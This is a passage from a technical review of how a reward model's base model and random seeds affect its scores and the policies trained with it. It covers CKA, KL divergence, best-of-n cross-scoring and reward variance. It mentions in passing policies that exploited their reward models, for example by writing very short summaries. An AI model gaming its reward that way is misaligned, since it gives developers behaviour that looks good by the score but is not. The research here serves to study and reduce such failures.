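Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one in the same position. With CKA it was 99.3% of the time, and with the versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. (With Transformers, the kind of network used in language models, all the measures did reasonably well.)

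The test assumes that networks trained from different seeds should have similar internal representations. That is reasonable for matching layers, but it favours measures that are less sensitive to the effects of initialisation, which we want to detect.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures detect changes that affect what a network can do. They took hidden states from the last layer of BERT and deleted directions one by one, starting with those of least variance. For each measure, they recorded how many directions they had to delete before the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds. For CKA, this took 97% of the directions, by which point the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the hidden states had fallen from 80% to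 63%, where guessing would give 50%. For the Procrustes distance it took about 85% of the directions, and for a weighted version of CCA about 55%.

The same study also tested a nested set of models like the one needed for reward models, with ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each. It compared each model's distance from the most accurate model with its shortfall in accuracy on unfamiliar examples. The rank correlation was 0.20 to 0.24 on questions about antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on questions about numbers, depending on the distance measure. It was 0.46 to 0.57 in an earlier experiment with 100 models fine-tuned from a single copy of BERT and tested on a different set of hard examples. Accuracy varied much more in that experiment, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, none of the measures predicted behaviour well when both seeds varied.

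CKA can also be low when two sets of hidden states hardly differ in function. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) used the hidden states of 10,000 images and moved those of one class further and further away, in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered hidden states fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one image far enough also reduced CKA drastically. They also retrained a network so that a chart of the CKA values between its layers looked like a Christmas tree or a carrot, and its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

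*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 similarity measures through six tests and found that none was best at everything. CKA came first overall for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for networks that process graphs. In one detailed example, using BERT models that classify film reviews, the rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the models' output probabilities was 0.48. Another test used groups of models trained to rely on a planted clue to different degrees, and checked whether models from the same group came out more similar than models from different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scored 0.38, and the best measures, which compare each example's nearest neighbours, scored 0.64. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use CKA to find out whether two reward models rely on different cues, such as length or politeness.

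### What a reward model inherits

Another problem, specific to reward models, is that same-base and cross-base pairs normally differ in CKA even before training on comparisons. The two models in a same-base pair start with identical hidden states, so their CKA is exactly 1. A cross-base pair starts with the CKA of its two base models, which is normally lower.

If preference training moves the hidden states only slightly, the gap will stay about the same whatever the preference data taught the models. The best evidence that training can move hidden states so little comes from language models, not reward models. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) further trained three models of about eight billion parameters each on some 27 billion tokens, mostly about mathematics, code and science, and then applied reinforcement learning. They compared hidden states from before and after the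 reinforcement learning on 200 texts from each of three sources, and found CKA above 0.998 in every layer. Yet the models' success rates on 200 unseen mathematics problems rose by 4.0, 21.5 and 21.4 percentage points.

A high CKA therefore doesn't mean that a model behaves as it did before. Further training can also change hidden states, as the 27 billion tokens of earlier training reduced CKA to about 0.41 in one layer of one model. Runwal and colleagues report margins of error of at most 0.0001 for the reinforcement learning figures, but these cover only the choice of texts. They did not repeat the training with new seeds.

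Reward model training uses a different loss and adds a randomly initialised output layer, so it may change hidden states more than reinforcement learning did. It may also change the final token's hidden state more than the average hidden state over all tokens, which Runwal and colleagues compared. Testing either possibility requires measuring hidden states in reward models.

CKA is also biased upward when the test set is small. If two models' hidden states were random noise with 4,000 independent entries, their CKA over n responses would be about 4,000 / (4,000 + n), or 0.95 for 200 responses, even though the models had nothing in common. The bias is smaller for real hidden states, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, but it is still safer to use thousands of responses or a version of CKA that corrects for it.

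CKA detects common ancestry well enough that *REEF* (2024) proposes it as a fingerprint for finding models copied from someone else's. Corresponding layers of a model and its derivatives had an average CKA of 0.993, while unrelated models had low values. A later test on 34 models in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) gave less clear results, with the fingerprint ranking a correct match first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. The raw and instruction-tuned versions of one Qwen model had a CKA of only 0.816, although this calculation first scaled every column to the same variance, which changes the values.

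Models with different starting weights can still have dissimilar representations after identical training. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) describes three networks trained on the same control tasks, starting from a language model, an image model and random weights. CKA between them was still low after training. This is the closest published parallel to reward models trained from different base models, but the starting points differed much more than Llama and Gemma do.

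Two models from the same family can have a low CKA. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared 23 language models and found that models from the same family were usually more alike. But the least similar pair, with a CKA of 0.106, was two Gemma 3 models of different sizes. They averaged CKA over all combinations of layers, so even a model compared with itself scored at most 0.92. The values also depended on whether the test text was encyclopaedia articles or mathematics problems.

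The pretraining seed may also explain some of the difference. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small Transformers from scratch on geometry problems about cities and found that CKA varied substantially between seeds on the same task. The arrangement of the hidden states also became nearly fixed in roughly the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising. If reward models behave similarly, CKA could stop changing while they are still learning from the preference data.

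### Two cases where CKA and scores disagree

The following example has four responses and three reward models whose hidden states have two entries each. Models A and B use the first entry as the score. Model C has the same hidden states as A, but its score is one tenth of the second entry.

| Response | Hidden state in A and C | Hidden state in B | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
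| 1 | (1, 10) | (1, 10) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −10) | (1, −10) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 10) | (−1, −10) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, −10) | (−1, 10) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A and B give identical scores, but their CKA is 0.0001. The second entry has 100 times the variance of the first and is uncorrelated between the two models, so it dominates CKA even though only the first entry determines the scores. If A started from Llama and B from Gemma, CKA would show a very large effect of the base model, but the choice of base model would not change the scores.

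A and C have a CKA of 1, but their scores have a correlation of 0. The ten models that share one frozen network but have different score layers (see the section on correlation) are a less extreme example, and their CKA would also be 1. Enough training should make their scores agree on responses like those in the preference data. But two score layers may still give different weights to a direction that the comparisons never tested, in which case their scores can differ on unfamiliar responses.

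### Narrower comparisons

An experimenter can make the comparison of hidden states reflect the scores more closely by leaving out parts that don't affect which response wins. No published studies appear to use either CKA or the narrower measures below to compare same-base with cross-base reward models, so the case for these measures is based on algebra.

One option is to subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's and calculate CKA on the differences. This removes whatever the two hidden states have in common, including much of what they encode about the prompt. It corresponds to removing C(x) from the scores, since the score difference equals the score layer's weights applied to this difference. The experimenter should skip the centring step here so that CKA stays the same when the two responses are swapped, which reverses the signs of one row in both tables. The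 differences still contain much that the score layer ignores, such as which response is in French, if language doesn't affect the score.

Keeping only the component of the hidden state h along the score weights w solves that problem. But that component is the score, up to a constant and a scale, so CKA becomes the square of the score correlation from the previous section. Squaring also makes the gap depend on seed noise. Cases A and B from the section on noise have the same base part, but their gaps in squared correlation would be 0.28 and 0.31.

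Regression can help explain why two reward models' scores disagree. Suppose a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model have poorly correlated score differences. The experimenter can fit a linear regression to predict the Llama-based model's score differences from the Gemma-based model's hidden-state differences, then test it on new pairs. If the predictions are accurate, the Gemma-based model's hidden states contain the relevant information, but its score layer weights it differently. If they are poor, the information is missing or not available in linear form. With thousands of hidden-state columns, the regression will fit noise unless it uses many pairs or a penalty on large weights.

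For two models from the same base, A and B, we can also divide their disagreement exactly. Ignoring the constant b, the difference between their scores for a response is

$$r_A - r_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot\frac{h_A + h_B}{2} \;+\; \frac{w_A + w_B}{2}\cdot(h_A - h_B).$$

The part before the plus sign comes from the score layers, and the part after it comes from the hidden states. Comparing the two would show whether the noise floor is mainly due to the random score layer or to changes in the rest of the network. This comparison doesn't work for cross-base pairs, because subtracting their hidden states is meaningless.

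A different approach is to look only at what changed in training. Let h₀ be the hidden state that the untouched base model gives for a response, and let Δ be h − h₀. CKA on the values of Δ no longer rewards two models for having the same h₀. However, most of Δ may have no effect on the score, and if Δ is small, it may consist largely of seed noise. It is more informative to apply the trained score layer to both parts:

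$$w\cdot h = w\cdot h_0 + w\cdot\Delta.$$

The term w·h₀ is the score the trained score layer would give if the rest of the network had never changed, and w·Δ is what the changes add. Both are numbers in the same units as the score, so the experimenter can correlate them between any two reward models. If the w·h₀ terms differ consistently between Llama-based and Gemma-based models but their total scores agree, preference training has compensated for a difference in the inherited features, and the base model has no remaining effect on those scores.

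### Can hidden states separate the base model from the seed?

CKA easily separates base models from fine-tuning seeds because reward models fine-tuned from the same base inherit the same hidden states. Same-base pairs will therefore probably be more alike than cross-base pairs with every new seed and at every data size. This gap would count as reproducible and durable, but it wouldn't be evidence that the base model affects any score. A small gap wouldn't rule out an effect either, because CKA gives very little weight to low-variance directions, and the score may depend on one of them.

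An experimenter who wants to know whether initialisation changes a reward model's preferences should first look for a gap in the scores. The regression and the split into w·h₀ and w·Δ can then help explain the source of any gap. Anyone who reports a CKA gap should also report its value before training, since only the change from that value can be due to the preference data.

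## Divergence of the resulting policies

Developers train reward models to change what a policy writes, so they can also compare two reward models by comparing the resulting policies. If the models' scores differ slightly, the policies may write nearly the same responses, or optimisation may amplify the difference until the policies behave very differently.

The simplest measure is pick agreement, which is how often two reward models give their highest score to the same response out of n responses to a prompt. By chance this would happen 1/n of the time. Cross-scoring measures how highly one model scores the response that the other picked.

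The usual measure of how much two policies trained with RLHF differ is the KL divergence between them. To estimate it, the experimenter samples responses from policy A, subtracts the log probability that B gives each response from the log probability that A gives it, and averages the differences. Log probabilities add up over tokens, so longer responses tend to produce larger divergences. The result also depends on which policy supplies the samples, so averaging both directions is safer.

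### How strongly the policy is optimised

The policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty has a known formula. If β is the weight of the penalty (written λ in earlier sections), the formula is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant C(x) cancels.

Suppose the starting policy gives three responses equal probability. Reward model A scores them 1, 0.9 and 0, and reward model B scores them 0.9, 1 and 0. The models differ only in how they rank the first two responses, which both score closely and far above the third. At β = 0.1, A's scores divided by β are 10, 9 and 0, which gives probabilities of 73.1%, 26.9% and nearly zero. B's policy swaps the first two probabilities. The log of the ratio of A's probability to B's is 1 for the first response, −1 for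 the second and 0 for the third, so the divergence is 0.731 − 0.269, or 0.46 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

| β | Policy A's probabilities | Divergence between the two policies | Divergence of each from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0%, 39.8%, 16.2% | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0.003% | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 99.995%, 0.005%, 0% | 10.0 | 1.10 |

The reward models are the same in every row, but the divergence goes from almost nothing to very large. With weak optimisation, both policies mainly learn to avoid the third response. With strong optimisation, each policy concentrates on whichever of the two nearly tied responses its reward model scores higher. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that, without regularisation, a tiny change in the scores of nearly tied responses can make the best policy jump from one to the other. A bonus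 for keeping the policy random, which is equivalent to the KL penalty when the starting policy is uniform, makes the policy change gradually.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an upper limit of R²/(8β²) on the divergence, where R is the range of A's score minus B's across all responses (the largest difference minus the smallest). In the example R is 0.2, so the limit is 0.005 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 0.1, only slightly above the actual values.

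A large divergence can still be unimportant. An identity in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) translates it into lost score:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B \,\|\, \pi_A) = J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B),$$

where J_A is a policy's average score under model A minus its KL penalty. At β = 0.01, the 10 nats between the policies correspond to a loss of 0.1, the gap between the two nearly tied responses. By either model's standards, the other model's policy is almost as good as its own.

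The scale of the scores matters too, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If model B's scores were 2, 1.8 and 0, twice model A's, the correlation would be 1, but at β = 0.1 policy A would diverge from policy B by 0.08 nats. Experimenters should therefore standardise the scores within prompts before using the same β for both models. Standardising the pooled scores is not enough, because if one model's prompt constants C(x) vary more, its differences within prompts shrink more, and C(x) then affects the policy.

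For standardised scores there is a simple link to correlation. Suppose that the two models' scores for the starting policy's responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Optimising for A raises A's average score by 1/β and B's by r/β. The log ratio between the two ideal policies is (r_A − r_B)/β, and its average over policy A's responses is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_B) = \frac{1-r}{\beta^2}.$$

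In case A of the section on noise, this formula gives 0.12 nats for same-base pairs and 0.30 for cross-base pairs at β = 1. The difference of 0.18 is exactly the base model's contribution, and it is the same in case B, where there is less seed noise. At β = 0.5 all these figures are four times as large. In theory, KL divergence therefore separates the effect of the base model from that of the fine-tuning seed as well as correlation does, provided β is the same throughout. But the formula describes ideal policies, which real training does not fully reach.

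### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

The founding experiment on this question comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 25 reward models per task and size have come up several times already. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Then they fine-tuned every copy five times for each of three tasks:

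- ranking summaries of Reddit posts,
- ranking an assistant's replies in a conversation, using Anthropic's helpfulness data, and
- judging whether a summary of a news article is factually consistent with it.

The third task used labels for single examples, not comparisons, so its models have no free constant.

On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points. From the smallest size to the largest, average accuracy rose from 65.8% to 71.4% on Reddit summaries, from 66.7% to 69.2% on conversations and from 86.7% to 91.3% on factual consistency.

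The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, with up to 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate replies per prompt. Two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, for both tasks and at every size.

They also had every model score the others' picks. With the largest models, a random summary scored 0.673 on average. A model's own best-of-16 pick scored 2.449 by that model's scores, a gain of 1.776. Other models from the same pretraining run gave the pick 2.256, so 89% of the gain remained. Models from other pretraining runs gave it 2.023, which leaves 76%. The same calculation for the other tasks and sizes gives:

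| Task and model size | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different seeds | Gain kept, same pretraining seed | Gain kept, different seeds | Gap in gain kept (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 69.5% | 44.7% | 94.9% | 80.9% | 14.0 |
| Summaries, 770M | 65.1% | 39.4% | 92.6% | 74.7% | 17.9 |
| Summaries, 3B | 56.7% | 40.0% | 89.1% | 76.0% | 13.1 |
| Conversations, 220M | 62.0% | 40.6% | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
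| Conversations, 770M | 57.9% | 41.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% | 10.6 |
| Conversations, 3B | 54.7% | 43.6% | 89.0% | 81.4% | 7.6 |

In every row, models that share a pretraining run are more alike than models that don't. All the models used the same architecture and corpus, so the difference comes from the pretraining seed. The effect is reproducible, since it appears in the average over five fine-tuning seeds for each pretraining run.

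The share of the gain kept is easier to interpret than pick agreement. If scores are jointly normal with correlation r, a response that stands out by a certain amount under one model stands out on average by r times that amount under another. The share kept therefore estimates the correlation, and the gap in it estimates the base part. Pick agreement at n = 2 can be used to check this, because it is ordinary pairwise agreement on responses from the policy. For the largest summary models, it was 85.9% with the same pretraining seed and 78.1% with different ones. The arcsine formula from the section on agreement converts these into correlations of 0.90 and 0.77, close to the 0.89 and 0.76 in the table.

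The share kept also depends much less on n than pick agreement does. As n rose from 2 to 64, pick agreement between the largest summary models from different pretraining seeds fell from 78% to 26%, while the share kept fell only from 76.4% to 75.9%. With 64 candidates there are often several good ones, so two models can pick different ones without either pick scoring badly under the other model.

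The conclusion about model size depends on the measure. Eisenstein and colleagues stress that the gap between pretraining seeds does not disappear with scale. For summaries, the gap in pick agreement fell from 25 points in the smallest models to 17 in the largest, but the gap in the share kept hardly changed. Pick agreement showed a smaller gap because noise from fine-tuning made even same-base models pick differently more often, not because pretraining had a weaker effect. For conversations, both gaps fell by almost half, so the pretraining seed seems to matter less in larger models. With only five pretraining seeds per size and no confidence intervals for these gaps, smaller changes in the table may be due to chance.

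### What happened during RLHF

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies on the summary task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and calculated the Spearman correlation between reward models' scores. The correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that disagreement between reward models grows during alignment. This is probably right, but a falling correlation does not prove it. A trained policy writes more uniform responses than the original one, and that alone can lower the correlation (see the section on correlation). The spread of the score differences would show whether the disagreement grew. They report how far each policy moved from its start, but not how far apart two policies trained with different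 reward models ended up.

The ensemble experiments give indirect evidence about the policies. Averaging the scores of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds cancels much of the noise from fine-tuning but leaves the effect of their shared pretraining run. Averaging five with different pretraining seeds reduces both. If the pretraining seed matters to the policy, ensembles with different pretraining seeds should do better, and they did. In best-of-64 on summaries with the largest models, a separate and larger reward model rated the selected summary above one from the original policy 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 90.0% for ensembles that did not.

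The contrast was greater in RLHF when the reward models were small and the penalty weak. On conversations with a penalty weight of 0.025, policies trained with single 220-million-parameter reward models got an average score of −0.35 from the larger reward model. An ensemble with one pretraining seed raised this to 0.04, and one with five pretraining seeds raised it to 1.22. Because the larger model had learned from the same preference data, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to judge the results for the largest reward models. In best-of-n, its ratings confirmed the advantage of varied pretraining on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on conversations. There was little difference on factual consistency by any measure. The researchers suspect that every reward model led to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

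Policies trained with reward models from different pretraining seeds sometimes behaved differently. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of replies were in list format. After RLHF with five reward models that had different pretraining seeds, three of the five policies used lists about half the time. The difference could come from the pretraining seeds or from chance in the policies' own training. Without repeated policy runs for each reward model, nobody can tell whether policies trained with the other two reward models would avoid lists again.

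The experiment provides only limited evidence about whether the effects persist. The reward models have at most 3 billion parameters and belong to one old model family. More importantly, the experiment did not vary the amount of preference data, so it cannot show whether more data would shrink the effect of pretraining. No later study appears to have repeated the full design with reward models. However, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing a pretraining run matters far more than sharing a post-training seed among safety-trained language models.

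### RewardBench 2 and the effect of lineage

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict a reward model's usefulness. For best-of-n sampling, the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models picked one response per question. The average mark for a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score.

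This policy was chosen because it is fairly weak. Stronger policies got most of their 16 responses right, so it mattered less which response a reward model picked.

The high correlation shows that better reward models pick better responses, but not whether equally good ones pick the same responses, so we can infer little from it about how much a reward model depends on its initialisation.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Nine of the reward models started from Tulu models and had learned from preference data with prompts like those in the PPO training. Each of them raised the policy's average to between 59.5 and 60.7, although the reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Reward models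 that started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced much worse policies, despite having the highest benchmark scores in the group.

Some of the 17 reward models differ only in their base model, with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Where two models have the same base and settings, the table gives both results:

| Preference data | Base model | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
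|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Tulu | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |

In two pairs of reward models with the same base and settings, the PPO results differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points. Results with Llama-based reward models were lower than with Tulu-based ones, by about 3.5 points with one dataset and 5 with the other. These drops look too large to be seed noise, although two pairs give only a rough estimate of that noise and each PPO result is the best checkpoint over several settings.

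Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Preference data had a similar but smaller effect. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO training, reached 57.0 and 58.5.

In one sense, the lineage effect shows that reward models depend on their initialisation, because the policy was the same in every run and changing the reward model's base changed the result. The relevant part of the initialisation is the instruction tuning, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same pretrained network. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, only the pretraining differed.

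But the effect may depend on the combination of reward model and policy. Llama-based reward models might train every policy badly, or they might train Tulu policies badly and Llama policies well. Malik and colleagues trained only the Tulu policy, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities. That would require training both policies with both kinds of reward model. If the Llama-based models did worse with both policies, the weakness would lie in the reward models, but if each kind did better with the policy related to it, the problem would be a mismatch.

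The best-of-16 results make it less likely that the Llama-based reward models are weak in general. They were better than the Tulu-based ones at choosing among the Tulu policy's own responses, and the problem arose only when the policy trained on their scores.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that reward models slightly favour responses from their own model family. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with their reward models. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu responses higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did, and the same pattern held for the other two families. The effect remained when the researchers separated the reward models by preference data. It might contribute to a mismatch in PPO, though nobody has tested this.

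A benchmark may also be a poor guide to policy training for other reasons. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved the policy. Accuracy on the prompts used for policy training predicted the improvement better.

### Reward variance

One possible explanation for the lineage effect is that some reward models give a policy too little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that a given policy writes to a given prompt:

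$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

This equals half the average squared score difference between two responses drawn at random. It is independent of C(x) but depends on the scale of the scores, so the researchers first put all the models on the same scale.

If a policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, the reinforcement learning gradient is close to zero, so training barely favours any of them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time is twice as long. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as in the reward model's own scores, however accurate the reward model is.

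An accurate reward model can still improve a policy slowly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and not on how far apart they are. One experiment used six reward models with a policy based on the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia. Five were trained, and the sixth was made by taking the "true" reward, itself a strong reward model, and squeezing its scores together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and it improved the policy much more slowly.

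Across the six models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only six models, and the squeezed one is an extreme case that the researchers built to make the point. High variance also doesn't guarantee a good result, because with an inaccurate reward model the policy can quickly increase the reward it is trained on without increasing the true reward.

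Differences in reward variance can make two policies diverge even if their reward models rank every response identically. A policy trained with a low-variance reward model is still near its starting point when training stops, while one trained with a high-variance model has moved much further. Part of a measured divergence may come from this difference in speed rather than from differences in how the reward models rank responses. Comparing the policies when both have moved equally far from the start, instead of after the same number of steps, removes much of this effect.

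Razin and colleagues also prove that one reward model can be better than another for one starting policy but worse for a different one, because reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. They then trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, three times for each combination, and found that the best reward model varied with the policy. The four reward models differ in much more than their base model, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of initialisation.

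Low reward variance would fit Malik and colleagues' results. It slows down PPO but does no harm in best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters. The Llama-based reward models may rank Tulu responses well but give them similar scores. Checking this would take little compute, because it only requires scoring a few thousand responses before any policy training.

A difference in score scale could also explain the drop. If the Llama-based scores were on a larger or smaller scale, the same KL penalty would have been too weak or too strong for them. Malik and colleagues repeated those runs with the penalty weight lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325 and the drop remained, so a modest difference in scale is an unlikely cause. Another possible cause is the second network that PPO trains to predict the scores. Many implementations start this network from the reward model, in which case changing the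 reward model's base would change both the scores and this network's starting weights.

### The noise that policy training adds

Reinforcement learning has its own random seed, which sets the order of the prompts and affects which responses the policy samples. Two policies trained with the same reward model but different seeds will therefore differ.

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three policies trained with identical rewards and settings but different seeds scored 66.0%, 65.2% and 62.7% on a set of school mathematics problems. The differences are sometimes larger. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) shows runs in which policies trained with certain seeds exploited the reward model so heavily that later rounds of training could not repair them.

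*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports 80 separate PPO runs, each training GPT-2, a small older language model, on the average score of the paper's ten reward models. Another reward model graded each resulting policy. The average grade was 0.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.28, and 29% of the policies did worse than the untrained GPT-2. Some of this spread comes from the limited number of responses graded per policy, so the policies themselves vary somewhat less.

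*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that if results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a true difference of 5 points between two settings takes 16 seeds per setting, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 99.

Which of two policies looks better can also depend on how long they have trained, so comparing them at a single step is risky. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares a policy trained with a specially trained judge to one trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge. The first policy's rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the second policy's rating was 542. These judges write out an assessment instead of giving a single score, but ordinary reward models could produce the same reversal.

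To separate the sources of noise, an experimenter needs a crossed design, in which every reward model trains a policy with every policy seed. This gives three kinds of pairs:

- Policies from the same reward model differ only because of the policy seed.
- Policies from two reward models with the same base also differ because of the fine-tuning seed.
- Policies from reward models with different bases differ for both of these reasons and because of the base model.

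The between-base gap is the average divergence of the third kind minus the average divergence of the second. Training only one policy per reward model still gives a fair estimate of the gap, because policy noise affects both averages equally. But the estimate is less precise, and the experimenter can't tell how much of the noise floor comes from the reward models and how much from policy training.

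With three policy seeds, the 20 reward models in the section on noise would need 60 reinforcement learning runs, and testing for a mismatch with a second starting policy would double this to 120. None of the studies above comes close to this scale. Razin and colleagues ran three policies per reward model but trained each reward model only once, while Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the reward model training but did not compare policy seeds.

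### Best-of-n on a fixed set of responses

Best-of-n avoids most of this computation because it involves no policy training, and so it has no policy seed. The experimenter samples perhaps 64 responses per prompt once, saves them, and scores them all with every reward model. A given reward model always picks the same response from a saved set, so any difference in picks must come from the reward models. The choice of prompts and responses still adds uncertainty, which the experimenter can estimate by resampling the prompts.

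The same saved scores can approximate the KL divergence between ideal policies. For each reward model, every response gets a weight of e^(r/β). Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for that prompt gives values that can be treated as probabilities, as in the three-response example. The calculation is easy to repeat for several values of β, but when β is small, one or two responses per prompt carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

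A fixed set can also miss the responses on which reward models from different bases disagree most. Best-of-n diverges from the starting policy by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 nats for n = 64. RLHF can go much further, so a trained policy may produce kinds of responses that the starting policy would almost never write. One remedy is to train a few policies with reward models from every base, add their responses to the set, and then freeze it. Every reward model then scores the same text, including the unusual responses.

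Cross-scoring on a fixed set, with several fine-tuning seeds for each base model, is the best way to detect a reproducible effect. The gap in the share of the gain kept estimates the same quantity as the gap in correlation, but gives more weight to the responses that selection favours. Pick agreement can show that an effect exists but is a poor measure of its size, because it changes with n and with seed noise. Divergence between trained policies is closest to what users would notice, but attributing it to the reward model's starting point requires repeated runs at both stages.

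For all of these measures, it is unclear whether the effect would persist with more training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their conversation models on about 22,000 comparisons, half of a 44,000-example dataset, and the gap between pretraining seeds might have been smaller with ten times as many.

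## Signed measures of a particular bias

Christian and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of preference data, training reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. They measured whether Llama-based reward models rank one class of words higher than Gemma-based ones do, which is narrower than measuring overall similarity. This measure has a direction as well as a size, so noise affects it differently than it affects overall similarity.

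### What averaging over seeds does

A distance between two reward models, such as the share of pairs on which they disagree, is never negative, and random differences keep it above zero. A signed measure can be positive or negative, and random differences are as likely to lower it as to raise it, so they cancel when we average over enough seeds.

Suppose we score each reward model by how many percentile points higher it ranks words about personal success than words about relationships. We train four reward models from each of two base models, pair them up at random, and subtract one score from the other in each pair. Here are two invented sets of results:

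| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average difference | Average distance (sign ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of the base model | +4 | −3 | +2 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Effect of 2 points | +6 | −1 | +4 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The second row adds 2 to every difference in the first. The signed average detects this shift, but the average distance is the same in both rows.

Real noise won't cancel exactly after four runs. If a new seed changes a model's score with a standard deviation of σ, and we train S models from each base, the signed average has a standard error of

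$$\sigma\sqrt{2/S}.$$

If runs from the same base model have a standard deviation of σ = 3 points, the standard error of the difference between two base models' means falls from 2.1 points with four runs per base model to 0.4 with a hundred. The average distance between two single runs has a floor. If the noise is normal and the base model has no effect, that distance is 2σ/√π, or 3.4 points, however many runs we train. An effect of 2 points would raise it only to 3.8. We can estimate the floor from pairs of runs from the same base model and subtract it, but we are then looking for a rise of 0.4 points instead of a difference of 2.

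Averaging over words or prompts doesn't replace averaging over seeds. A score based on hundreds of words has little word-by-word noise, even in a single run. But one seed may happen to bias a whole run towards words about success, and using more words or prompts only gives a more precise estimate of that run's bias.

### Ten public reward models and 54 questions

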